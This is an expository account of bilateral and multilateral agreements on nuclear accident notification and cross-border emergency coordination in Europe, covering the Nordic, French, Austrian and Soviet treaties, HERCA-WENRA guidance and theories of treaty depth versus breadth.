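The 1963 agreement between Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the IAEA on help after radiation accidents restricted what a helping state could disclose. Under Article VII of the *Nordic Mutual Emergency Assistance Agreement in connection with radiation accidents* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1965), a state that sent help needed the consent of the state it was helping to comment publicly on the accident or pass on anything it had learned. If Sweden had sent a team to Denmark, it would have needed Danish permission to tell Norway what the team had found.

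In their 1963 agreement, the four states accepted binding settlement of disputes, by arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Their later notification agreements contain nothing similar. The 1963 agreement dealt largely with costs and liability, and a ruling on those is still useful years later, much more so than a ruling that a warning should have come sooner.

In November 1976 the same four countries agreed on guidelines for nuclear sites near their borders. Under the *Exchange of Notes between Denmark, Finland, Norway, and Sweden*, a country that planned a nuclear facility had to send its neighbour the relevant documents on the site and, later, on the construction and operating licences. The documents had to arrive early enough for the country planning the facility to consider the neighbour's comments before deciding. Either side could ask for talks on safety if it gave reasons.

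The guidelines let the neighbour give its views on a project but not block it. They also exempted any facility that the building country considered insignificant for its neighbour's safety, so that country decided whether to tell its neighbour about a project at all.

### Barsebäck

Denmark has never had a nuclear power plant. Its government halted plans for one in 1976, and parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985. But in 1975 Sweden opened the Barsebäck plant about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, across the strait between the two countries. An accident there could have affected the Danish capital, but Danish officials did not regulate the plant. Danish governments pressed for its closure throughout its working life.

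Officials from the two countries had cooperated informally on the plant's safety since 1970, five years before it opened. Two joint committees then studied it. The second reported on 26 March 1985, and 16 days later the governments signed an agreement based on its recommendations.

Sweden undertook to give a Danish authority much of what its own regulators had on the plant. According to the Swedish text in the IAEA's collection, this included:

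- monthly and quarterly operating reports
- half-yearly reports on events that affected safety
- the plant's safety analysis and its technical operating rules
- the regulator's periodic safety reviews
- documents on modifications that mattered for safety
- accounts of faults in safety equipment, and of what the operator had done about them.

The Swedish nuclear inspectorate had to tell a named Danish official about any significant disruption as soon as possible. A pump failure that shut down a reactor could qualify, even without a release, an evacuation or any danger to Denmark.

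In return, Denmark promised to let its public read the documents in full and to tell Sweden how Danish authorities reacted to them. Publication made sense because the dispute was partly about trust, and Danes who wanted the plant closed were unlikely to be satisfied with their government's assurance that it had seen the documents. The two governments also agreed to coordinate the alarm levels at which they would inform each other and mobilise their emergency services.

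Each government promised only to "work towards" most of these results, and Swedish secrecy law took precedence over the promise to share information. The agreement did not give Denmark a say in whether the plant should run. Sweden shut the first reactor in 1999 and the second in 2005, 14 and 20 years after signing.

Chernobyl prompted Denmark and Sweden to extend their exchange of information to all their reactors and spent fuel facilities and to add a firm duty to warn. The new agreement took effect when they signed it on 21 October 1986, six days before the Convention entered into force.

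### Sweden and Finland, clause by clause

Sweden and Finland signed a similar agreement in Helsinki on 25 February 1987. Finland and Norway signed one with almost identical wording on the same day.

**Articles 1 to 3** cover the agreement's scope and the countries' duties in normal times. Each country must give the other up-to-date information on its nuclear facilities' design, safety systems and emergency plans, and report periodically on how the facilities are operating. If the information leaves the risk of a release unclear, the receiving country's authority can ask for consultations.

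**Article 4** contains the main trigger. A country must directly notify the other "forthwith" of an abnormal safety-related event at a nuclear facility if:

- the event may have effects outside the facility, and
- it leads the authorities to inform the public or raise the level of emergency preparedness.

The unofficial English translation in the IAEA's collection omits raised preparedness, but the authentic Swedish and Finnish texts both include it. A plant may well raise its alert level before anyone tells the public, so a reader of the English version alone would think that the duty begins later than it does.

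Once radioactive material has escaped, Article 5 requires the country to supply the information on the Convention's list, keep it up to date, and answer questions promptly as far as reasonably practicable.

**Article 6** covers accidents at the other sources on the Convention's list, such as a factory that makes medical isotopes. For these, the Convention's later trigger applies, but the notice must go directly to the other country rather than through the IAEA.

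**Article 7** requires notice of abnormal radiation readings that lead to public information or raised preparedness, even if the radiation came from abroad.

Articles 8 to 11 preserve earlier agreements, make the duty to share information subject to each country's secrecy laws, and allow either country to leave with six months' notice. The two authorities must agree on what counts as an abnormal event or reading.

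If this agreement had existed on 28 April 1986, Sweden would probably have had to notify Finland that morning. The managers at Forsmark had raised the alert level because they suspected a leak from their own plant, so Article 4 would have applied. Once they knew the radioactivity came from elsewhere, Article 7 would have applied. Decision 87/600 would not have required either notice.

Article 4 of the Danish-Swedish agreement of 1986 goes further and requires notice when preparedness is raised inside the facility, even if there is no possibility of effects outside it. The 2008 leak at Krško would probably have required a notice under this rule, because the plant declared its lowest emergency level, but probably not under the Finnish-Swedish rule, because nobody expected any effect outside the plant.

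These triggers still depend partly on what the country with the accident does. A government that did not inform its public and left its emergency level unchanged could argue that it had no duty under Article 4. But raising a plant's alert level is a much smaller step than evacuating a town, and operators usually do so earlier, so there is less to gain from delaying it.

### Six agreements compared

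| Agreement | Trigger | Information owed after the trigger | Channel | Information in normal times | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France and Switzerland**, October 1979 | An emergency that may have radiological consequences and may affect the other country | Time, place and nature; the release and its likely course; weather and water conditions; protective measures | Alert centres in Zurich and in the French border departments | None | Six months' notice |
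| **France and Luxembourg**, 1983 | An incident or accident that may affect the other country; also lesser events that may worry people near the border | The same, plus the cause | Alert centres in the French border departments and Luxembourg's interior ministry | None | Not until the last nuclear power plant in the border region closes |
| **Denmark and Sweden**, October 1986 | An abnormal event or reading that leads to public information or raised preparedness | How the event develops; after a release, the Convention's list | Directly between the two states | Plant design, safety systems, emergency plans and operating reports | Six months' notice |
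| **Finland and the Soviet Union**, January 1987 | The Convention's trigger; also abnormally high readings near the border that may matter to the other country | The Convention's list | Finland's radiation safety centre and the Soviet atomic energy committee | Operating and technical information on plants within 300 km | One year's notice |
| **Finland and Sweden**, February 1987 | As for Denmark and Sweden, but an event at a plant must also be one that may have effects outside it | How the event develops; after a release, the Convention's list | Directly between the two states | Plant design, safety systems, emergency plans and operating reports | Six months' notice |
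| **Denmark and the United Kingdom**, November 1987 | An actual release that could matter in the other country; also abnormal readings that come from elsewhere | The Convention's list | A system for the two authorities to agree on | Safety information, including plant openings and closures | Six months' notice |

A bilateral agreement can cover less than the Convention does. The Convention covers an accident from which a release is likely, but the Danish-British agreement applies only when a release "results". If a British reactor were failing but nothing had escaped yet, Denmark would have to rely on the Convention for its warning.

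The Danish-British agreement, however, requires more than the Nordic ones on radiation readings. If either country records abnormal radiation from outside its territory, it must tell the other, whether or not it has informed the public. Norway and the Netherlands likewise promised in their *Memorandum of understanding* (1989) to notify each other immediately of any abnormal radiation levels. Neither pair shares a land border. A country gives up little by making such a promise, since reporting radiation from abroad does not usually mean disclosing an embarrassing accident of its own.

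### France and its neighbours

France's agreements with Switzerland, West Germany and Luxembourg are mainly about communications. They came before the Convention and share much of their wording. Each side sets up alert centres that can send and receive messages at any hour. At least once a year, they test the whole line from the plants to one country's centre and on to the other's.

The centres are close to the border. In the 1981 agreement between France and Germany, which the IAEA reprints, France's centres are the prefectures (the national government's offices in each department), and Germany's are the interior ministries of its border states or the district authorities they choose. A French prefect could therefore warn the neighbouring German state without going through Paris, Brussels or Bonn. This route would avoid a delay like the one after Krško, when the official notice took about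 two hours to get from the German federal authorities to the states.

A centre that receives a message must also be able to call the sender back to rule out a false report. When a Slovenian form described a real leak as an exercise in 2008, Austrian officials could have cleared up the error with one call to the right office.

In an emergency, France and Germany may each send one or two liaison officers to the other's territory if the border authorities agree. The officers may bring their own communications equipment and report home, so the neighbour would not depend entirely on what the country with the accident chose to tell it.

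All three agreements also cover non-civilian emergencies that could have radiological effects across the border, although neither side has to reveal military secrets. Decision 87/600 cannot cover such emergencies because the Euratom Treaty does not apply to military uses. France could therefore be required to warn Switzerland about an accident at a military site that it would not have to report through ECURIE.

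The German and Luxembourg agreements also require notice of events at civilian plants that pose no danger across the border but may worry people living there. This would cover the contained leak, which both the Convention and ECURIE leave out, if local people were likely to hear of it. Rumours spread quickly across a border, and mayors need the facts to answer questions about a foreign plant, even when nobody has to take shelter.

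These three agreements don't cover sharing information in normal times, but France and Germany had another arrangement for that. In 1972 their officials began comparing the safety of the French plant at Fessenheim, near the border, with that of a similar German plant at Neckarwestheim. An exchange of letters in 1976 turned this work into a permanent commission that was to meet at least once a year.

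In the collection, France's arrangement with Belgium, another neighbour, is much weaker. The 1982 understanding follows a standard text that France also used with Egypt, Japan, Morocco, South Korea, Spain and Britain, so Belgium gets much the same terms as countries far from France. It works as an exchange between regulators, who quickly share news of serious operating incidents and of reactor shutdowns they have ordered. It sets up no alert centres or round-the-clock line, and the information is confidential by default.

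### Austria and Czechoslovakia

Austria has no nuclear power plants, but several of its neighbours do. Its 1982 agreement with communist Czechoslovakia, which the IAEA reprints in German and Czech, has perhaps the best notification trigger in the collection.

Under Article 6, a country had to notify the other immediately after a malfunction that could lead to a dangerous release, unless it could *rule out with certainty* any danger to people across the border. A country in doubt therefore had to give a warning, whereas the Convention makes it easier to wait.

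The same article required a country to warn its neighbour no later than when it began measures to protect its own people near the border. Protective measures therefore triggered the duty to warn, as did possible harm, so a government could not evacuate its side of the border and withhold the warning because it was still assessing the risk to the other side.

In normal times, each country had to measure radioactivity around any plant near the border. The samples included air, drinking water, surface water, soil and crops, and the measuring points had to lie mainly between the plant and the border. The other country received the results at least once a year, and immediately if they changed significantly. Experts were to meet at least six months before a new plant started up.

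The agreement's weak point was that its rules for plants near the border applied only to those the two governments had designated in an exchange of notes. The country building the plant had to propose the designation, so Austria could not add a Czechoslovak plant by itself. The agreement also restricted the information Austria received to offices that needed it to protect the public, whereas Denmark had promised to publish the Barsebäck papers.

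In May 2024 Austria listed bilateral agreements with Belarus, the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Russia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Switzerland and Ukraine, according to the Working Group on Emergencies' *Emergency Preparedness and Response Country Fact Sheets* (2024), a set of summaries from European radiation authorities. Of these ten countries, only Poland has never operated a nuclear power plant. Italy, which shares a long border with Austria but has closed its plants, isn't on the list. Austria seems to have chosen its partners mainly by where the reactors are.

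### Agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia

Finland made its notification agreement with the Soviet Union on 7 January 1987, seven weeks before its agreement with Sweden. The Soviet agreement was more urgent because Finland had a long border with the Soviet Union, which had kept silent about the Chernobyl accident for two days in 1986.

Article 4 of the agreement essentially repeats the Convention's conditions, so Moscow did not accept an earlier trigger for its own accidents. For accidents outside the Convention's list, the two governments say only that they "are ready" to notify each other, and the country with the accident judges whether the effects could be significant.

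The agreement also adds to the Convention by naming the offices responsible on each side and requiring direct notice. Each country must also report abnormally high radiation that it detects within 300 kilometres of the border, even if the source is elsewhere, if it could matter to the other country. The two exchange operating and technical information on plants within the same distance, which includes the Leningrad and Kola plants but not Chernobyl, roughly 1,000 kilometres from Finland.

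The distance limit made the agreement easier for the Soviet Union to accept, since it had to answer Finnish questions about only a few plants. But it also meant that the Soviet Union did not owe Finland routine information about Chernobyl, even though its reactors were the same type as those at the Leningrad plant.

Under Denmark's agreement of November 1987, the Soviet Union would report at least once a year on plants in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Kaliningrad, and in the part of the Leningrad region within 300 kilometres of the western Soviet border. Four years later the three Baltic republics were independent and Moscow no longer had plants there to report on, which shows how a treaty that lists specific regions can become outdated when borders change.

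In 1987 the two German states also agreed to notify each other of accidents under the Convention and of unusually high radiation readings, and to exchange details of their reactors, including the type of containment and the safety systems. Information about a planned plant was due only after the government had approved construction. The Nordic guidelines required it before approval, when the neighbour's comments could still affect the decision.

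In the collection, Eastern governments promised Western countries less than the Nordic countries promised one another, though Austria's agreement with Czechoslovakia had a strong trigger. Even the weaker agreements had some value, because they created a direct line between named offices in countries that otherwise had little reason to trust each other's statements about reactors.

#### Since 2022

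Little is public about how the agreements with Russia have worked since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Austria still listed both Russia and Belarus as partners in May 2024. Bulgaria still listed Russia, according to the Working Group on Emergencies. These listings suggest that neither Austria nor Bulgaria had formally ended its agreements, but they do not show whether anyone still answers the phone, tests the line or sends annual reports.

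The Nordic countries have reduced their dependence on any single agreement. In *The Nordic Manual (NORMAN)* (Nordic Authorities, 2006), revised in 2019, their radiation authorities agreed to share whatever they learn through bilateral channels about events at nearby nuclear plants. If Russia warned only Finland, the other Nordic authorities would still hear of it, but the arrangement doesn't help if Russia warns nobody.

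### Why pairs promise more

The treaty texts do not explain why two states accept duties that a larger group does not, but their terms suggest some reasons.

Two states can limit the duty to share information to the plants that concern them. Sweden could hand over the Barsebäck files because it was dealing with one plant and one worried neighbour. Making the same promise to every party to the Convention would have meant sending technical documents on all Swedish reactors to governments with no use for them, and perhaps to some that Sweden did not trust with the details.

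A false alarm also does less harm when it reaches only one other country. When Slovenia alerted all of ECURIE to a harmless leak, the news spread across Europe within hours and its environment minister had to apologise. A call from a French prefecture to its German counterpart about a similar leak would probably have attracted much less attention. Officials can accept an earlier trigger for notification if a mistake would lead only to an awkward phone call.

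Two authorities that meet every year can also work with vague terms. Sweden and Finland left the meaning of "abnormal safety-related event" to their regulators, who could settle it with examples from plants they both knew. More than a hundred governments would find that much harder, and would probably end up with the definition the most reluctant government could accept.

Finally, the country with the plant has its own reason to share information. Denmark could not close Barsebäck, but it could make the plant a permanent grievance between two friendly governments. Sharing information generously was a fairly easy way for Sweden to keep the dispute manageable. A distant country with no grievance would not have this leverage.

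### Where pairs fail

Bilateral agreements leave gaps because states have to negotiate each one separately. The EU's 27 members would need 351 agreements to connect every pair. In 2019 Cyprus listed only one partner, Greece, and said it had begun work on agreements with other neighbours. The IAEA's 1990 collection includes British notification agreements with Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands but none with Ireland, which is closer to Britain than any of them. Radioactive clouds also travel beyond neighbouring states. After Chernobyl, even a perfect agreement between Finland and the Soviet Union would not have helped Austria unless Finland had passed on the news.

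An agreement may have the same wording for both countries, but one often has more to report than the other. Denmark had few nuclear facilities, while Sweden had several power plants. Austria was in a similar position to Denmark in its relationship with Czechoslovakia. The country without reactors needs the agreement more and has little nuclear information to offer in return, so what it gets depends on its political weight and the other country's goodwill.

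Neither Luxembourg nor France can end their agreement while a nuclear power plant is still operating in the border region. This seems an obvious protection for a small country beside a large one with reactors, but most of the other agreements here allow either side to leave with six months' notice. The Convention requires a year. Several pairs of states have thus accepted stricter duties than the Convention's but can withdraw from them with less notice.

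Enforcement is weak as well. The Finnish and Danish agreements with the Soviet Union leave disputes to negotiation, and the Nordic notification agreements have no procedure for resolving them. Secrecy laws limit most of the promises to share information. Among friendly governments this may not matter much, because an official who withholds a report has to face the same colleagues at the next meeting. When relations break down and the neighbour has most reason to worry, the meetings stop too, and the agreement loses most of what made it work.

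## How neighbours coordinate protective measures in the first hours

Even after an early and complete warning, a government has to decide what its people should do. Two governments with the same information can decide differently because each works from its own plans and dose levels.

### Why the same facts lead to different advice

HERCA's *Country Fact Sheets*, which Europe's radiation protection authorities compile, list the doses at which European countries would take each protective measure. These are the levels for three countries:

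| Measure | Austria | Bulgaria | Croatia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltering | 1 mSv for under-18s and pregnant women, 10 mSv for adults (projected) | 5 to 50 mSv (avertable) | 100 mSv in 7 days |
| Iodine tablets (dose to the thyroid) | 10 mGy for under-18s, 100 mGy for adults under 40 (projected) | 5 to 10 mSv for under-18s and pregnant or breastfeeding women, 50 to 100 mSv for others (avertable) | 50 mSv in 7 days |
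| Evacuation | 50 mSv (avertable) | 50 to 500 mSv (avertable) | 100 mSv in 7 days |

A projected dose is the dose people would receive without protective measures. An avertable dose is the part of it that a given measure would prevent. For radioactive iodine in the thyroid, a dose has the same numerical value in milligrays (mGy) and millisieverts (mSv).

Suppose an accident at Slovenia's Krško plant left the dose rate at 100 microsieverts an hour for a week in parts of both Austria and Croatia. A person who stayed outdoors for all 168 hours would receive 16.8 millisieverts, not counting anything inhaled. Under their national dose thresholds, Austria would advise everyone to shelter, while Croatia would not do so until the dose was about six times higher.

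Austria and Croatia could also disagree about who should take iodine tablets. A child facing a thyroid dose of 30 millisieverts would qualify in Austria but not in Croatia. A fifty-year-old facing 200 millisieverts would qualify in Croatia, but Austria's criteria stop at age 40.

Neighbouring countries can reasonably set different thresholds for protective measures, because a lower threshold prevents more exposure and disrupts more lives, and experts can weigh those effects differently. But people near the border hear both governments' advice, and when it differs, some will conclude that one government is panicking or the other is hiding something.

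Countries also plan for different distances. If Bulgaria declared a general emergency at its Kozloduy plant, it would evacuate the area within two kilometres and then the area within 30. The plant is close to the Danube, across the river from Romania.

French local information committees, which follow nuclear sites for residents, see this as a serious weakness. Their national association, ANCCLI (2021), says protective measures differ significantly between countries, which could cause great difficulties around plants near borders. It also complains that authorities on either side of a border do not coordinate what they tell the public.

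At workshops on emergency planning in 2015 and 2016, states preferred to coordinate their responses better in cross-border cases rather than adopt the obvious remedy of common dose criteria for all of Europe, according to slides from the European Commission (2016).

### The HERCA-WENRA approach

HERCA and WENRA, the association of western Europe's nuclear safety regulators, developed a way to coordinate without common criteria. They published it in October 2014, after European governments had reacted to Fukushima in very different ways. The HERCA-WENRA approach is a recommendation with no legal force of its own.

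Neighbours start coordinating before any accident, by learning each other's plans and agreeing how they will communicate. When an accident happens, their authorities exchange information directly and early through existing bilateral and international channels.

In the first hours, the neighbour follows the rule "we do the same as the accident country", provided that it considers the accident country's response consistent. If the accident country evacuates everyone within five kilometres and the border is three kilometres away, the neighbour evacuates its part of the circle too. The rule also covers the accident country's recommendations for the neighbour's territory. The neighbour's regulators are supposed to advise their government to follow these recommendations.

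Once there is time to talk, the countries consult each other instead of copying measures. They work towards a common situation report that all of them accept, and they can look for compromises on measures, timing and public statements.

HERCA (2019) defines the approach's "early phase" in a glossary as only the first hours, when there is no time for discussion. The IAEA's "early response phase" may last from days to weeks. An official who confused the two might keep copying a neighbour's protective measures long after both sides had time to compare evidence.

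#### The distances

The 2014 approach recommends two sets of distances around a nuclear power plant:

| Measure | Detailed plans ready | General strategy for extending the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | Up to 5 km | Up to 20 km |
| Sheltering and iodine tablets | Up to 20 km | Up to 100 km |

A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres covers about 31,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Belgium and 25 times the area within 20 kilometres. Hardly any country could prepare that area in the same detail, which is presumably why the approach asks only for a general strategy. In much of Europe, such a circle would also include part of another country.

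#### When almost nothing is known

At Fukushima the tsunami cut power and communications, so the Japanese authorities had to decide on protective measures without knowing the state of the reactors. The second part of the approach is a fallback for an accident like that. Officials rely on only three factors: whether the core is at risk of melting, whether the containment is intact, and the wind conditions. The smaller distances apply if the core may melt but the containment is holding, and the larger ones apply if the containment may have failed.

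The first factor, the risk of a core melt, is vague as written. HERCA points out that this risk is never zero while a plant exists, so officials need something they can observe. It commends the French method of estimating how long the core will stay covered with water.

HERCA also limited when officials can use the fallback. They must know or presume that a severe accident is under way and be unable to get the missing facts within a reasonable time. Poor information alone does not justify using it, because information is nearly always poor at the start of an emergency. Nor does the lack of a dose forecast, because forecasts take time to prepare. Without these limits, governments might evacuate very large numbers of people when a telephone call to the plant would have shown there was no need.

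Only the accident country may start the fallback. HERCA's reason is that its regulators have the expertise to judge the plant.

### Turning a bilateral agreement into a working plan

Most agreements between neighbours are not detailed enough to support this kind of coordination. HERCA found them "usually of a very general nature". The agreements between France and its neighbours, for instance, do not cover what happens if Strasbourg is told to shelter and the German town across the Rhine is not.

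HERCA published guidance on bilateral arrangements in 2015 to fill this gap. Countries can rewrite the agreement or add supporting documents to it. At a minimum, the two sides should:

- commit themselves to coordinating what they do in response
- aim to align protective measures along the border
- agree how to consider the whole affected area, regardless of the border
- agree how coordination will change between the first hours and later
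- settle who exchanges information, who coordinates and who decides.

The third item goes beyond copying. A measure that is easy on one side of the border may be dangerous on the other if there is a hospital, a prison or a chemical plant there. If the first country evacuates after considering only its own villages, the second must either respond differently or carry out an evacuation that could do more harm than good. HERCA wants the two countries to work through such cases in advance, since there will be no time in the first hours.

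The guidance also covers direct lines between named offices and a language that both sides can work in. Recipients should be able to tell whether each piece of information is official, unofficial or awaiting validation. Each country's crisis centres should have fact sheets on its neighbours' arrangements.

Countries may also send liaison officers to each other's crisis centres. These officers pass information in both directions and can catch misunderstandings early, but take no part in decisions. An embassy employee can do the job if necessary.

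Neighbours should test this coordination by taking part in each other's exercises. HERCA distinguishes between observing an exercise and being actively involved in it. Observers learn how the other country works. Active involvement means that both countries open their crisis centres and make decisions under the bilateral arrangement, which is the only way to find out whether their decisions match.

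### The Nordic version

Nordic authorities have taken coordination further than most. They have had a joint working group on emergency preparedness since 1993, which typically meets twice a year, and its cooperation manual gives practical instructions for carrying out their bilateral agreements.

According to the Nordic Authorities' manual, a country in an emergency should inform all the others at the same time, without waiting for them to ask. Countries send important information in writing and in English, with conclusions and decisions first and details available separately. The authorities use shared office addresses rather than personal contacts, so that communication doesn't depend on who is on duty.

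The threshold for getting in touch is low enough to include minor incidents that interest the media and even rumours that have proved false. An authority in doubt should notify, because an unnecessary notice is better than a missing one. The manual also quotes ECURIE's 2017 operating instructions, which call for an alert when urgent measures are only being considered, earlier than Decision 87/600 itself requires.

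Each authority promptly tells the others what it recommends and the assessment behind it, including when it recommends *not* acting. If politicians have restricted trade or travel for reasons other than radiation, it reports that too. The countries aim for compatible decisions. Where they don't reach them, officials in each country should be able to explain what the other Nordic countries decided and why. This seems a realistic aim, because residents can accept a difference more easily when someone can explain it.

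Under another of the manual's rules, an authority that hears nothing should assume that its neighbour has no new information or advice to give. This avoids many calls, but it looks riskier because the authority would have no way to tell a broken connection from a lack of news.

The Nordic countries have also agreed on common criteria, which the wider European group declined to do. Their joint guidelines, known as the Flag Book, first appeared in 2014. The 2024 edition takes account of newer EU and IAEA standards and of Nordic experience, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Protective Actions in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* (2024). This edition has separate parts for the urgent phase, the early phase and the transition out of the emergency.

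The guidelines use both dose criteria and *operational intervention levels*, which are readings at which officials should act. These levels save time because a detector measures the dose rate, not the dose a person will eventually receive. *Joint Nordic nuclear research to strengthen nuclear emergency preparedness*, by Andersson, Linde and colleagues, cites the IAEA's finding that in 2011 Japan's criteria for sheltering, evacuation and iodine were set as projected doses, with no measurable equivalents.

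For example, Nuclear Engineering International reported that the 2014 edition advised people to stay indoors when the dose rate reached 100 microsieverts an hour. Sheltering was generally to last no more than two days, because keeping people inside soon causes other harm. If the radiation was still too high for people to go out after that, the authorities were to evacuate them. Someone who spent two days outdoors at 100 microsieverts an hour would receive 4.8 millisieverts, nearly five times the EU's present annual limit for a member of the public. At 10 microsieverts an hour, people, especially children, were advised to spend less time outdoors.

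With a shared level, the same reading in Copenhagen and in nearby Malmö, Sweden, should lead to the same advice. Before the cloud arrives, though, officials must rely on forecasts, which can differ. Andersson and colleagues note that Denmark, Norway and Sweden use one decision-support system and Finland another. The Nordic weather services let all the countries see one another's model results, and the manual recommends comparing calculations before deciding on measures, if time allows.

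The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Protective actions in nuclear or radiological emergencies* (2020) also builds on the criteria in national planning for events other than power plant accidents.

### How far states have put this into practice

Seven years after the approach appeared, many authorities had little experience of using it, according to a European Commission study. *Study on the effective implementation of EP&R requirements* (Pouleur, 2022) presented that study while it was at an early stage. The study team sent 147 questions to 36 nuclear safety authorities and 19 civil protection bodies in and around the EU, and received 25 complete responses.

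The preliminary results indicated that neighbours held too few joint exercises and apparently knew too little about each other's plans and resources. They also indicated a need for exercises designed specifically to test the HERCA-WENRA approach, if possible with the people who would make the decisions. The real position may have been worse, because more than half of the questionnaires were never returned, and authorities that had done nothing about the approach had less reason to answer 147 questions.

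The study team planned cross-border case studies for March 2022. Each would present the same three-step accident to a regional group of countries, with some playing the accident country and others its neighbours, and ask what they would do at each step. This can reveal contradictions between national plans with little effort. But the countries would answer questionnaires, not respond in real time, so the studies could not show whether two crisis centres would agree within an hour.

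Technology is another obstacle. Emergency staff in many countries use a real-time platform, a shared system for viewing readings and following the situation. If two neighbours' platforms aren't connected, they may have to describe the emergency to each other by telephone, even when each has an excellent picture of it. An international exercise in 2015 and 2016 exposed problems with cross-border communication, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) later surveyed 19 member countries and the EU about these platforms. The NEA's *Real-Time Platforms for Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Preparedness and Response within Countries* (2024) recommends more work on connecting them, for example by building interfaces.

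HERCA treats this work as unfinished. Its *Emergency Preparedness and Response* lists promoting the approach and monitoring its implementation among the tasks for 2023 to 2027.

### Following a neighbour one does not trust

A government might well object to letting the country that had the accident determine its first decisions, because that country may be incompetent or have reasons to play the accident down. For example, a neighbour that copied the Soviet response to Chernobyl in 1986 would have done almost nothing in the first hours.

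Under HERCA's approach, a neighbour aligns its protective measures with the accident country's only in the first hours, and only if it thinks the response is consistent. Even then, alignment is one factor in the decision, alongside the radiation itself, the available resources, and the economic and social consequences. The accident country should also tell its neighbours, under their bilateral arrangements, the basis for its assessment of the situation.

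This answers the charge that states lose control of their decisions, but it is less convincing on how a neighbour should judge the response in the first hours, when the neighbour knows least. The best available check is the accident country's own plan. If Romanian officials know that Bulgaria intends to evacuate out to 30 kilometres, and Bulgaria evacuates only to two, they can ask why. But they need to know the plan beforehand, and the Commission's survey suggests that many authorities do not know their neighbours' plans well enough.

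The rule probably does more good between countries that already trust each other. France and Germany could easily give conflicting advice because their dose levels differ, even if neither doubted the other's honesty, and copying for a few hours would prevent that. The condition would often fail between hostile governments, and each would go back to its own plan and detectors. The fallback offers little help here because a neighbour may not start it, even if the accident country refuses to say anything.

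The war in Ukraine led HERCA to adapt the approach in 2022 to possible accidents at Ukrainian nuclear plants. *Communique #3* (2022) describes the resulting guidance as a set of principles based on radiation safety and an incentive for neighbouring countries to act together. According to *Application of the HWA* (2022), the wider work included identifying what information to share and creating a forum for discussion with Ukraine. In an accident at the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, however, Ukraine would decide on measures for the people under its control while Russian forces held the reactors and much of the information about them. Neighbours that copied Ukraine's measures would be following a government that might know little more about the plant than they did.

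## Deep agreements among few states and shallow agreements among many

Sweden and Finland promise each other earlier warnings than the Convention requires, but the Convention binds far more states. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether agreements must, as a general rule, give up *depth* to gain *breadth*. Depth is how much an agreement requires of its members beyond what they would do anyway, and breadth is how many of the relevant states it binds. A *club* is a limited group of states that accept deeper duties towards one another than a universal treaty imposes.

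### What a good compliance record shows

By the early 1990s, several scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. These scholars blamed breaches on vague wording, weak administrations and changed circumstances, and recommended advice and money rather than sanctions. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) replied that states may keep their treaties because they choose ones that are easy to keep.

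They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts. One district has cut rehearsals by 75%, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other's, so she concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music. A count of mistakes means little without a measure of difficulty, which for treaties is depth.

Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100% to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so each side must threaten a longer punishment. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

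Downs and colleagues include oil tankers among their real cases. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, though the new rule was also much easier to check. A notification trigger based on an evacuation is likewise easier to check than one based on a forecast.

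The argument is a reason not to read too much into ECURIE's record. Belgium's late alert about Fleurus seems to have complied with Decision 87/600, but counting it as a success would repeat the board member's mistake. Norbert Pelzer makes much the same point in legal terms when he complains that the Convention creates duties only for the willing.

The claim that deeper duties need stronger enforcement fits nuclear notification less well. The Nordic agreements have some of the earliest triggers for notification but no procedure for settling disputes. One explanation is that the depth of a duty depends on the state accepting it as well as on the wording. Sweden would probably have telephoned Finland about a serious reactor fault anyway, so the agreement required little change in its behaviour. The same clause would have required a much larger change from the Soviet Union.

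### Starting small

If deep duties are hard to enforce, states could limit an agreement to governments that will seldom want to break them. Downs and colleagues raised this possibility in 1996, but said they did not know whether states had to choose between depth and a large membership. They developed the idea in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), which favours starting with a small, committed group and admitting others later.

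A simplified version of their model has eleven states around a shared sea, numbered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. The members choose a single limit for everyone by majority vote, so the result is the limit that the middle member prefers. The middle member is state 6 if all eleven states join, but state 3 if only the first five join, which makes the limit much stricter. The founders can then admit other states as they become willing to accept a strict limit.

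In a later paper on trade agreements, *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large founding groups have more varied preferences, which discourages deep cooperation. They expect no trade-off between breadth and depth in follow-up agreements.

ECURIE's history only partly supports this strategy. The 2013 directive deepened EU members' duties, even though the number of members had more than doubled since 1987. However, the newer members entered ECURIE because they joined the EU, not because anyone selected them for their willingness to report accidents.

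States can also deepen their cooperation without a new legal text. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, distinguishes how deeply members commit on paper from how deeply they cooperate in practice. ECURIE's operating instructions call for earlier alerts than the Decision does, so cooperation in practice would deepen if duty officers followed them.

### When members can owe different things

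In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) traces the trade-off to the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. In the shared sea example, a reluctant state weakens the limit for everyone because there is only one limit. If the treaty gives that state its own looser limit, the keener states have no reason to relax theirs, because polluting more themselves would not make the treaty more attractive to the reluctant state.

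In his model, one state proposes a separate limit for each member, and the others accept or refuse. If a member later cheats, the rest return to their old pollution levels for a time.

Gilligan gives an example with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2 units, even though the fifth state still emits 1.34. If the other four exclude it, the total is about 3.5. The four also cut their own pollution by less, emitting about 1.47 units between them instead of 0.84, because the fifth state's reduction was part of what made deeper cuts worthwhile.

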